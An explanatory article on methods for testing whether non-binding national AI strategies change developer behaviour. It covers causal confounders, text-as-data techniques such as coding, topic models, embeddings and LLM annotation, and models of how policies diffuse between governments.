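# How researchers test whether non-binding national AI strategies change what AI developers do

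## What is a non-binding national AI strategy, and what would count as an effect on developers?

A non-binding national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals for artificial intelligence (AI) without placing any legal duty on developers. Developers here are the companies, laboratories and research groups that build AI systems, and the individual researchers and inventors who work in them. The goals usually include more research, more skilled workers, wider use of AI and some assurance that it will be safe. Since developers can legally ignore a strategy, researchers ask whether anyone outside government acts differently because it exists.

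Canada published what most observers regard as the first national strategy in March 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and found that 49 had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 governments were writing one. These counts measure only publication. Stanford HAI warns in *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, that its own map of strategies records "policy intent rather than actual progress".

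The totals also depend on the definition. Faveri and Bhasin counted any document that is strictly about AI and covers an entire country, which includes an "action plan" but not a digital strategy with a chapter on AI. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), an early survey for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, defined a strategy as a set of coordinated government policies. The United States had no strategy by that definition in 2018, although it was spending heavily on AI research.

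The narrower definition is better for measuring effects. If the strategy includes the money, then "strategies raise research funding" is true almost by definition. It therefore helps to use "strategy" only for the document, and "implementing instrument" for any budget, grant programme, purchasing rule or pilot zone (a city or district where the government tries out a policy) through which the government carries it out.

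### Two recent strategies

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* illustrates the difference between a non-binding strategy and binding rules. It consists largely of "Recommended Policy Actions", more than 90 of them by the count in FedScoop's *Trump AI Action Plan details race with China*, and most are addressed to federal agencies. One is to change purchasing guidelines so that the government contracts only with developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) whose products are "free from top-down ideological bias". The plan doesn't require anyone, including agencies, to do this, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*. But President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan that do bind agencies, including one that restricts federal purchases of "biased" models.

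Suppose a developer then adjusts its chatbot to keep a federal contract. The order clearly contributed to the change. It is much harder to tell whether the plan did, because the White House released both on the same day and might well have issued the order without the plan.

Canada's second-generation strategy raises a different difficulty, which is separating its new measures from earlier ones. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) sets targets of 250,000 new AI-related jobs in five years and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. The government also promised a public supercomputer, new privacy legislation and purchasing that would make the state an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms. Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* mentions a $500 million Tech Growth Fund and a further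 $700 million for a fund that helps firms get computing power. Yet according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026), the package of more than C$2 billion mixes new measures with ones the government had already announced. A researcher who credits the whole sum to the June 2026 document will overstate what it did.

### Soft law, and how much of it has teeth

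Strategies are a form of what lawyers call soft law. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. It also includes voluntary programmes, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and private standards, and much of the evidence about non-binding AI policy comes from these other instruments. An important difference is that a code of conduct is directed at developers, whereas most of a strategy is directed at the government's own departments.

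Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled the largest inventory of AI soft law, which they described in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Governments created 36% of the programmes. Only about 30% had any publicly disclosed mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee, staff training or an outside check.

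That 70% shows that, in the first wave, most organisations that published AI principles or recommendations gave outsiders no way to see how they would carry them out. It doesn't measure national strategies today. *Soft law 2.0*, a companion article, gives the cut-off as 31 December 2019, and at least 46 of the 95 strategies now in existence came later. The database also mixes government documents with company principles and professional codes. Its biggest category, "recommendation/strategy", holds 344 of the 634 programmes but covers far more than national strategies. And a programme may have a mechanism that its owners never wrote about.

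Soft law can influence developers without state enforcement if someone has the power to refuse them something they want. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem-cell research, where the top journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. A scientist who ignores the standards breaks no law but cannot publish in those journals. Government purchasing can work the same way, because a buyer as large as a state can write a voluntary guideline into its contracts.

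### The route from document to developer

A non-binding strategy affects developers through several steps. A government announces the strategy and, if anything is to follow, gives an agency a budget or a task. Investors, laboratories and universities take the announcement or the budget as a signal of where public money and official favour will go. Finally, somebody makes a decision that they would otherwise have made differently. For example, a firm opens a laboratory, a researcher changes topic, or a company tests a model before release.

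China's experience since 2017 illustrates each step. In July of that year the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth more than 1,000 billion yuan by 2030. Dutton classed it as a "guiding" document, one without funding when first announced, as were half of the 18 strategies in that survey. The Chinese government later announced a US$2 billion AI park for up to 400 companies. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local*, China's national plans normally set a direction, often without concrete steps, and ministries and local governments then supply those steps. At the last step, Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely more on financial support than on commands to bring AI firms into line with Beijing's objectives.

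The chain from a strategy to developers can break at any step. By late 2018, governments had begun to carry out five of the nine unfunded strategies in Dutton's survey. A step can also be skipped, since an investor may act on the announcement alone. In the United States, a strategy would have to influence developers mainly through the signal it sends, because public funding is so much smaller than private investment. Stanford HAI put federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, which is about 7% of the $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. Even if a strategy doubled the public share, the increase would be difficult to detect in the total.

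Researchers look for the end of this chain in four places:

- Funding and research. The candidate measures in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) include AI patents, papers, researchers, postgraduate programmes and start-ups. They are easy to count, and every one of them can rise without any help from a strategy.
- Company practices, such as whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities or publishes what it finds.
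- Government purchasing, which changes the state's behaviour first and reaches developers through the terms of contracts.
- Later law. Here the strategy would act on developers at one remove, by making a statute more likely or by shaping its content.

In all four, the effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the document (the counterfactual). Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it, usually from countries or firms that the policy did not touch. This estimate can reverse the apparent result. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied inventors in 42 countries before and after national AI policies, a category that includes grants and fellowships as well as strategies. After the policies, inventors' output kept rising in the countries that had adopted them, but more slowly than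 in the countries that had not, so looking only at the adopters would have made the policies seem successful.

### What people expect strategies to do

Some people expect non-binding strategies to change very little, because a government under pressure to have a position on AI can relieve most of that pressure just by publishing a strategy, which takes little effort. Some evidence supports this view. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as "light on timelines and details". Faveri and Bhasin, who coded the text of 74 strategies, found ethical use of AI among the principles of 68, while fewer than 30 had a focus on legislation and regulation. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, calls even the Chinese strategy, which foreign commentators often treat as a master plan, "a loose slogan rather than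 a concrete policy plan".

Zeng also argues, though, that Beijing keeps the slogan vague on purpose, so that provinces and firms with quite different interests can all find something in it and join in. This makes Zeng's argument a poor fit for the claim that strategies do nothing. A symbolic slogan that sets provinces competing for central support may still affect spending.

A related expectation is that strategies coordinate. Ministries, universities and investors learn from a strategy which problem others are about to work on, and this makes it safer for them to work on it too. The British innovation foundation Nesta takes this view of China, at least in part. It compares the 2017 plan to the lead goose of a flock, and counts more than 20 provinces that had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. If strategies coordinate, money and research should shift towards the priorities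 a government has named, and faster than in similar places where no government named them.

Others see strategies as a precursor to binding law, the statutes and regulations that courts can enforce. Anna Jobin, who studies AI guidelines, told Tech Monitor that with new technologies soft law comes before hard law because it is much faster to make. Canada's strategy fits this view, since in it the government promises legislation on privacy and online safety. But Angela Daly, a legal scholar, told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to look active and so fend off regulation, and *Soft law 2.0* acknowledges that soft law can be a substitute for regulation as well as a precursor. Several recommended actions in the US plan are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. A test of whether strategies lead to binding law therefore has to allow for the possibility that some reduce it.

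### Why "it happened after the strategy" proves little

Codification is when a document records what developers or local governments were already doing, and Chinese provincial AI policy is an example. Nesta counted more than 15 provincial governments that published AI policies in the name of carrying out the central plans. But Zeng found that 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and all 14 announced more after July 2017. Many of the later plans continued or modified the earlier ones, and Zeng suggests that some provinces relabelled old plans to win central money. Large Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets", according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Nesta's count and Zeng's are compatible, but it remains unclear how many of the later provincial plans would have appeared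 anyway.

A strategy can also mention legislation that was already under way. In December 2025 Canada's government introduced the Protecting Victims Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes, and in June 2026 it listed the bill among the background facts to its AI strategy. If Parliament passes the bill after that, a simple tally of laws that followed the strategy will include it, even though the bill came first.

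In cases of anticipation, developers act because they expect binding law, rather than because of the non-binding document. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. On 2 August, binding duties for the same developers began to apply under the EU's AI Act. A company that published its first safety assessment that September may have been following the code, but the binding duties gave it a strong reason to publish one anyway.

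Some shocks also affect every country at once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI investment and political attention would have jumped both in a country that published a strategy the next spring and in a neighbour that published nothing. Stanford HAI shows that the number of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress stayed low and flat from 2020 to 2022, then surged in 2023. That surge can be explained without a new national strategy. AI development was also changing before the first strategies. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, analysed patents from 1980 to 2019 and found that the sharp changes in trend came mostly after 2010. They cite growth of about 55% a year in AI patent applications for robotics and control between 2013 and 2016, before Canada had published a strategy.

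Comparing countries that have a strategy with countries that don't is difficult because the two groups were different to begin with. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reported that by 2023 two thirds of developed economies had a strategy, compared with 30% of developing countries and 12% of the least developed. A raw comparison of AI investment in the two groups would therefore mostly measure wealth. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, so late adopters also differ from early ones, and the number of countries without a strategy keeps falling. Faveri and Bhasin's list of governments with neither a strategy nor a plan for one includes Afghanistan, the Holy See, North Korea and Tuvalu, from which researchers can learn little about what France would have done without its strategy.

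## How are strategy documents turned into data?

Comparing countries with and without a strategy treats all strategies as the same, though their contents differ widely. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, counted 219 proposed policy tools in China's strategy, 135 in Hungary's and 10 in Austria's. If strategies affect developers at all, a document that lists grants and laboratories will probably do more than a short statement of principles. To test this, researchers must convert each document's contents into numbers, an approach they call text-as-data.

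Researchers first have to choose the documents, which can be difficult. For the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) started with the OECD's database of AI policies, but many of its links were dead because governments often move or delete pages after a change of administration. They had to find the documents for China, Qatar and Russia elsewhere. In nine countries, including the United States, Canada and India, the national plan consisted of more than one official document.

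### Hand coding with a codebook

A codebook is a list of questions or categories, each with a definition, that readers apply to every document in the same way. This produces a table with a row for each document (or for each measure in it) and a column for each question or category.

Djeffal and colleagues, with a team of trained assistants, identified 1,829 individual measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU and sorted the policy tools in them into nine types. Direct public investment was the largest type, with 816 entries, compared with 158 for laws and other hard regulation and 146 for guidelines and other soft frameworks. They then compared each country's mix of tools with four idealised state roles. Ten strategies resembled both an "entrepreneurial" state, which drives the technology forward itself, and a "regulatory" one. So the common idea that governments must choose between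 promoting AI and regulating it doesn't fit what most of these governments proposed.

Researchers usually check their coding by having two people code the same documents independently. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes this check in unusual detail. It covers non-binding guidance from 35 US states and Puerto Rico, which is addressed to schools rather than AI developers but raises the same coding problems as national strategies. Two coders answered 30 questions about each of the 36 documents, such as whether it included "an actionable plan, timeline, or roadmap", and agreed on 86.3% of the 1,080 answers.

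Raw agreement overstates coders' reliability, because two people who answer yes or no by tossing a coin will still agree half the time. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when coders do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. Memon and colleagues got 0.73, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement.

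A high kappa means that two people applied the codebook alike, but both may have applied it badly. Faveri and Bhasin, who compared 74 strategies to see whether they were converging, guarded against this by storing the exact passage behind every code, so that anyone can dispute a decision. For example, they gave Spain's 2024 strategy the code "Increase High-Skilled AI Workers and Graduate Students", partly because it reports that several Spanish universities "have created new courses" in AI. The code fairly summarizes the strategy's themes, but those courses already existed, so a researcher would be wrong to treat the code as a new policy.

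### Topic models, from LDA to BERTopic

Hand coding is slow, and coders mostly find what the codebook asks about. A topic model, which needs no codebook, uses statistics to group words that tend to occur together. People then work out what each group is about.

The classic topic model is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA). The researcher chooses a number of topics, and the program assigns every word in every document to a topic at random. It then reassigns the words one at a time, favouring topics that are already common in the document and often contain the word. Suppose there are two topics, A and B, and the program reaches the word "grant". In this document, 80% of the other words currently belong to A and 20% to B, while "grant" makes up 2% of A and 3% of B. The weights are 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 for A and 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 for B, so the program puts the word in A with a probability of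 0.016/0.022, or about 73%. (The real formula adds small constants so that no probability is ever zero.) After many passes, the assignments stabilise.

A topic model produces a list of probable words for each topic and estimates the share of each document that belongs to each topic. It does not use word order. Researchers name the topics by looking at the most probable words in each one and deciding what they have in common.

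Because the topic-modeling program starts at random, two runs on the same documents can produce different topics. Singh and colleagues therefore built many models and kept the topics that recurred. They set the number of topics at 15 for 54 national plans and reported eight. One topic, with top words that included "workforce", "hardware" and "benchmark", was prominent in the plans of the United States, China and Japan. Another connected Spain with much of Latin America. They chose between models using coherence scores, which are statistical estimates of how easily a person could interpret a topic. This is a weaker check than comparing the output with documents coded by hand.

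BERTopic is a newer method that groups whole passages by meaning. A language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025 in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*. They split each document into sentences and computed an embedding for each sentence. The software then grouped the embeddings into 227 clusters and listed the typical words of each. Two of the researchers separately assigned themes to the clusters, then agreed on 100 themes. About 14% of the clusters made too little sense to label.

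For a human comparison, a legal researcher also coded the EU's AI Act and 2019 ethics guidelines by hand, finding 59 themes in the Act and 52 in the guidelines. When checked against hand coding of a sample of documents, BERTopic was more accurate than LDA and easier to interpret.

The study's main finding is that EU documents focused on ethics, data governance and vulnerable groups before the AI Act and on enforcement, documentation and risk assessment after it, while attention to the environment and the future of work faded. This shift is weak evidence that the EU's priorities changed, because the two groups contain different kinds of document. All four earlier documents are non-binding texts by an expert group, while the later ones are a statute, two sets of guidelines on applying it and a code of practice for complying with it. Enforcement would be a bigger theme in the later group even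 if the EU's priorities had stayed the same.

### Comparing embeddings directly

Researchers can also use embeddings for a simpler comparison that doesn't involve clusters. The standard measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, they multiply the two lists of numbers together item by item, add up the products, and divide the total by both lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0.

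Memon and colleagues compared sentences by the similarity of their embeddings. They treated a similarity of at least 0.80 as a close paraphrase, at least 0.90 as a near-duplicate and at least 0.98 as practically verbatim, and found 88 shared sentences at the strictest level. Such cut-offs are conventions and vary with the embedding model, so checking them requires a person to read sentence pairs on either side of each cut-off.

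Embeddings capture the subject of a sentence better than its degree of commitment, which is a weakness for research on strategies. "The government will fund a supercomputer by 2028" and "The government may consider funding a supercomputer" will usually score as very similar, though an investor would treat them quite differently.

### Scoring by a language model

The newest technique, prompting a language model, is the closest to hand coding. The researcher gives the model the codebook and the document, and the model returns a code or score for each item, preferably with the supporting passage. This makes it practical to classify thousands of texts, and researchers now use it to filter large collections such as the OECD's policy database.

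There is fairly good evidence that large language models can code texts for simple yes-or-no questions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated such tasks from 14 published political science studies. Models tended to disagree with people on the same texts where people disagreed with each other, so a disagreement between a model and a coder may mean that the text is ambiguous rather than that the model is wrong. The paper proposes running several models and sending people the texts on which the models differ.

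Memon and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a third coder after their two human coders had discussed and settled their differences. They gave the model the codebook and some examples, and its answers differed from the settled ones in 145 of 1,080 cases. When the coders rechecked those cases, they accepted the model's answer in 60. For instance, both had recorded that Delaware's guidance did not discuss deepfakes, but the model cited a passage about people who "manipulate media in order to impersonate others". So more than 5% of the answers the coders had agreed on were wrong, as were 85 of the model's 145 alternatives. The coders rechecked only the disputed cases, so they would have missed any mistake the model also made.

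Classification is less reliable for harder categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses language models to classify about 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of mostly American AI policy kept by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The *AI Governance Map* reports that the models tended to classify a document as covering a subject whenever it contained governance language. It also warns that the models misunderstood the category "governance failure" so badly that the result for it is unusable. The first error worries me more for national strategies, because they are full of governance language whether or not they contain any policy.

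When a language model scores documents, the results can depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They therefore wrote scoring rubrics with help from subject experts and used a model calibrated on those rubrics as a benchmark for commercial models. Researchers who skip this step should at least publish the prompt and model version, and run the scoring more than once.

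### Three maps that disagree

Once each strategy is a row of numbers, researchers can group countries by the kind of strategy they wrote. The best-known groups are American innovation, European regulation and Chinese state direction. *How countries write their AI futures*, by Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers in LSE Business Review, tests whether strategies fall into these three groups. It scores the latest strategy of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores are based on meaning rather than keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different words.

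The researchers combined the scores into two measures. The first is the balance of ethics and regulation against growth and innovation. The second is the emphasis on delivery, meaning growth, innovation, public services and data. Clustering on all eight themes then produced four groups, none of which matches the three models. One group includes the United States, Britain and Australia, but also Sweden, Italy, Brazil and Bangladesh. Another includes France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. A third includes China, India, Japan and Estonia. The fourth, which includes Finland and the United Arab Emirates, consists of strategies that cover every theme only lightly.

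The article includes no comparison with human readers, although the data are public. It acknowledges that its results depend heavily on the choice of document. It used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and says that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country differently.

The earlier studies grouped countries differently again. Singh and colleagues grouped the American plan with China's and Japan's. Djeffal and colleagues placed the United States, France and Sweden closest to the market-oriented and self-regulating types, and Germany on the opposite side, with the entrepreneurial and regulatory states. China and Japan are fairly close in all three studies, but the position of the United States changes each time, and France and Germany are together in one study and apart in another.

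The three classifications differ partly because governments published new strategies between the studies, and partly because counting policy tools, counting words and scoring themes measure different things. I don't think any of the three is simply wrong. But a researcher testing whether "regulatory" strategies affect developers differently from "growth" strategies would be comparing different sets of countries depending on the classification, so a result that holds under only one of them is weak.

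### Tracing influence through copied wording

Text reuse analysis detects shared wording rather than shared themes. A program lists every distinct sequence of, say, five consecutive words in each document. It then counts the sequences that two documents share and divides by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either document.

Suppose one strategy contains 1,000 distinct five-word sequences, another contains 800, and 90 occur in both. Adding 1,000 and 800 counts the shared 90 twice, so together the documents contain 1,710 distinct sequences. The overlap is 90/1,710, or 5.3%.

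A single copied passage of 94 words would account for all 90 sequences, because a passage of *n* words contains *n* − 4 five-word sequences. Thirty seven-word names of laws and agencies, such as "the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act", would also account for all 90, at three sequences each, but would not be evidence of copying. Counting only longer sequences removes most of these coincidences.

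Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word sequences in the school guidance. A copied 30-word sentence counts as 21 of these sequences, so there are far fewer copied passages. For example, Wyoming's guidance reproduces a template by TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template.

The West Virginia and Utah documents share distinctive wording because both copied a third text, from TeachAI. Someone who didn't know about TeachAI could easily conclude that one state had influenced the other, since the overlap would be exactly the same if either had copied the other. The formula is symmetrical, so it cannot distinguish between these cases, and Memon and colleagues present their counts as undirected for this reason.

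Dates give only limited evidence of which document copied another. An earlier document can't have copied a later one, but 72% of the school documents have no version history, and the study used only the latest version of each. Oregon published its first guidance in August 2023, before any other state, but its current version is from June 2026. If Oregon now shares a phrase with another state, either could have copied it from the other.

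Acknowledgements show which document borrowed from which, but they are rare. The states cited each other 61 times, and one state explicitly adopted another's material in only eight of those cases, as when Wisconsin presented a passage as "borrowed from" Washington. The others were footnotes and lists of resources. Of the 36 documents, 28 cited TeachAI, and states in the same region were no more alike in their sources than states far apart. This suggests that the common source shaped the documents more than imitation between neighbours did. Even where the direction of borrowing is certain, text reuse shows influence only on the officials who drafted a document. It does not show whether the document affected schools or, in the case of a national strategy, developers.

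### Translation, length and vocabulary

Translation can create patterns that have nothing to do with policy. Singh and colleagues ran non-English strategies through Google Translate and similar tools. One of the top words in their Latin American topic was "axis", a literal translation of the Spanish *ejes*, which strategies use for their main objectives. Spain and Latin America may well have similar policies, but the topic partly reflects the fact that their documents were in Spanish. I suspect spelling affected other topics too, because the British spellings "centre" and "programme" are among the top words for Germany, the EU and the Commonwealth, but not for the United States.

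Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, prepared the strategies of six Gulf countries more carefully. They hired professional translators for the Arabic texts, had the results translated back into Arabic as a check, and kept a glossary of AI terms in both languages. They also had to recover about 17% of the text from images, with an estimated error rate below 5%. Doing the same for 95 documents would be expensive.

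Length distorts nearly every metric, because a long document has more room to mention things. The school guidance runs from 2 pages in Hawaii to 408 in Illinois. When Djeffal and colleagues counted policy measures that refer to responsible AI, entrepreneurial and regulatory states had significantly more of them. When they used the share of each strategy's measures instead, nearly all of these relationships disappeared. Shares are less reliable for short documents, since a single measure in a strategy with 10 is worth 10 percentage points. Length also affects estimates of text reuse. If a government copied an entire 1,500-sequence pamphlet into a strategy with 100,000 sequences, the overlap would be only 1.5% of the strategy, so it helps to also report the share of the shorter document that appears in the longer one.

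Vocabulary changes quickly in this field. AI companions and deepfakes appear mostly in school guidance that states issued or updated in 2026. A state that left them out of its 2024 guidance may have cared just as much about children's safety. Comparisons of each country's latest strategy have the same problem, because one country's latest may date from 2019 and another's from 2026. Comparing documents from the same year avoids this but makes the sample much smaller.

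### What the numbers can measure

With these precautions, a strategy's text is good evidence of a government's stated priorities. Researchers can also score how concrete the document is by checking whether its passages name a responsible body, an amount of money or a deadline. Canada's target for AI adoption, which has a figure and a date, would score high, while a promise to "foster innovation" would score zero.

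Many codebooks are too coarse to capture how specific a document's commitments are. Memon and colleagues recorded only whether a topic was present, and 92% of the school documents mentioned teacher training, but the guidance typically left out who should run it and what it should cover. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, found that some of 25 national strategies include extensive subsidies, tax credits and purchasing requirements to stimulate demand for AI, while others merely acknowledge that such measures exist. A yes-or-no code would treat the two alike. This matters for research on effects because a strategy that only acknowledges tax credits gives developers little to respond to.

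The text of a strategy cannot show whether anyone acted on it. The 816 public investments that Djeffal and colleagues counted are proposals, and the count would be the same if governments had funded all of them or none. A computer program also usually cannot tell new money from old in a mixed package like Canada's. Concrete wording is not a reliable sign of action either, since a detailed plan can go unfunded and a vague one like China's may still lead to spending. Coding a strategy therefore gives researchers data on the supposed cause, and they need other sources to measure the outcome.

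## How do AI strategies spread between governments, and why does that matter for measuring effects?

Governments rarely write an AI strategy without looking at other governments' strategies. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when earlier choices in some countries systematically affect later choices in others. Diffusion matters for measuring effects because it helps determine which countries have a strategy, and because one country's strategy may change what happens in countries that have none.

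### Learning, competition, imitation and pressure

Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* (2012) sorts explanations for diffusion into four mechanisms, each with a different prediction about who will adopt next and what they will copy.

When policies spread through learning, policymakers use other countries' experience to estimate what a policy would do. We would expect them to adopt a policy after it has visibly worked elsewhere, and to copy the parts that worked. Early adopters of AI strategies can hardly have done this. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 26 date from 2019 or earlier, when the oldest, Canada's, was about two years old. Drafters in other countries could learn from Canada how to write a strategy and get it approved, but not how it would affect developers.

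When policies spread through competition, governments respond to rivals to attract or keep investment, firms and skilled workers. The next adopters are likely to be countries that compete for the same resources, even if they are far apart, and they are likely to copy or outbid whatever attracts those resources, such as tax breaks and research grants. Competition can also delay a policy. A city may put off a restaurant smoking ban for fear that diners will go to the next town, and a government might put off strict AI rules for a similar reason.

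Imitation means copying a government because of who it is, whether or not its policy works. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) compares learning to avoiding a hot stove after watching someone get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. If AI strategies spread by imitation, we would expect smaller or poorer countries to follow prominent ones fairly quickly, and to copy the title and language more faithfully than the budget. International organisations can make this easier by publishing a model. The OECD outlined what AI strategies should cover in 2019, and many governments wrote theirs afterwards.

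Pressure (usually called coercion in this literature) comes from a more powerful government or an organisation that controls something the adopter wants. If pressure from an organisation drives adoption, strategies should cluster among its members and close to its deadlines, and they should cover what it asked for. According to Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, the EU's coordinated plan of December 2018 called on every member state to have a strategy by the middle of 2019. The member states missed the deadline, though many began drafting. Faveri and Bhasin's sample has 18 strategies from 2019, more than from any other year, which fits pressure from the EU and the OECD's outline equally well.

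### The usual model of adoption

To test these mechanisms, researchers estimate each country's chance of adopting in each year. A common version of the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bX* + *cS*, where *S* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability that a country without a strategy publishes its first one this year, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. Using the natural logarithm of the odds keeps *p* between 0 and 1 whatever the value of the right-hand side. *a* is a baseline for the year, shared by all countries. *X* is the country's own traits, such as income per head or the size of its AI research sector, and *b* is how strongly those traits affect adoption.

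*S* is the share of a country's linked partners that already had a strategy at the end of the previous year, with closer partners counting for more. For each of the *n* other countries, *y* is 1 if that country had a strategy by then and 0 if it did not, and the weight *w* measures how closely the two countries are linked. The weights add up to 1. The number *c* measures diffusion. If it is zero, other governments' choices make no difference to whether a country adopts. A country drops out of the data after it adopts, because it can no longer adopt for the first time.

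Suppose a country would have a 10% chance of adopting a strategy if none of its partners had one, which is odds of 0.111. If *c* is 1.5 and half of its partners have adopted one, *cS* is 0.75, which multiplies the odds by *e*^0.75, or about 2.12. The new odds are 0.235, a probability of 19%.

Researchers represent different mechanisms of spread by changing how they weight other countries. They can give weight only to neighbours, or weight countries by how similar their exports are, which captures competition, or by shared membership of an organisation. They can include several versions of *S* in the same model.

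Shipan and Volden used such a model to study smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. When they tested imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction in a given year if its nearest larger neighbour already had one. When they added measures of learning, competition and pressure, the coefficient for imitation fell by more than half, to an increase of roughly 58% in the odds of adoption. Much of what had looked like imitation was probably learning. They then replaced other cities' current laws in the model with their laws from two years earlier. The coefficient for imitation nearly halved again, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter, which is consistent with imitation happening quickly or not at all.

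State smoking laws had the opposite effect from the EU's plan. Once a state had its own law, the odds that a city there would pass one fell by 26%, or by 94% if the state law barred local rules. A higher government's action can therefore replace a lower government's policy as well as prompt it.

This analysis would be hard to repeat for AI strategies. Shipan and Volden measured learning by the share of a state's population already covered by similar local laws. They defended this measure by arguing that smoking restrictions had worked and that cities seldom repealed them. Nobody can yet say the same of AI strategies, so a positive *c* might reflect imitation just as easily as learning. There are also far fewer data. Including all 205 states for the nine years from 2017 to 2025 would give at most 1,845 observations and 95 adoptions, against more than 32,000 observations in the smoking study.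 That may be enough to detect diffusion, but probably not to separate four mechanisms. *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at Cambridge's Bennett School, is now examining how AI policies spread across countries.

### Why similar strategies don't prove diffusion

Most of the existing evidence concerns how alike the strategies are. In Faveri and Bhasin's coding, published in August 2026, 71 of the 74 national strategies support AI research, 68 endorse ethical use, 61 aim to build national capacity and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. The strategies have less in common on more contentious items. Only 23 have a human-rights goal and 15 a national-security goal, fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity among their principles.

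Faveri and Bhasin conclude that strategies are converging and that the trend sped up after 2020. They take this as support for the idea of a structured international process in which later adopters build on earlier ones. But the most common items leave little room for a trend. For example, only three strategies don't include support for research, so at least 32 of the 35 published by the end of 2020 must already have had it.

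Principles such as explainability and reliability, which became more common after 2020, leave more room for change. However, Faveri and Bhasin plotted raw counts rather than percentages because some years have so few strategies, so part of any rise may reflect the number of documents. Their sample also includes updated strategies alongside the originals, so any resemblance between Canada's 2017 and 2022 strategies is continuity within a single government.

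Even a clear trend would not show diffusion. If every government that looked into AI found that it had too few researchers, nearly every strategy would promise more research and training, even if no minister had read a foreign strategy. Copying Canada would produce the same result. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs because some tribes might have taken theirs from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original". Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

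The adoption model only partly accounts for shocks that countries share. Its yearly baseline *a* absorbs a shock that affects every country equally, but ChatGPT presumably mattered more to countries with large software industries. Because those countries also trade and compete with each other, the model could attribute to diffusion what was really a similar response to the same product.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because governments can influence each other and still end up with different policies. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which covers governments' public lists of the AI systems they use, makes this point about diffusion in general. Gilardi describes a distinction by the political scientist Kurt Weyland that helps explain it. Specific models, such as Chile's private pensions, tend to spread with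 few changes, while broad principles produce much more varied results as they spread. Ethical use of AI is a principle, so one would expect many governments to adopt it and then disagree about consultation or human rights, whether or not they took it from each other.

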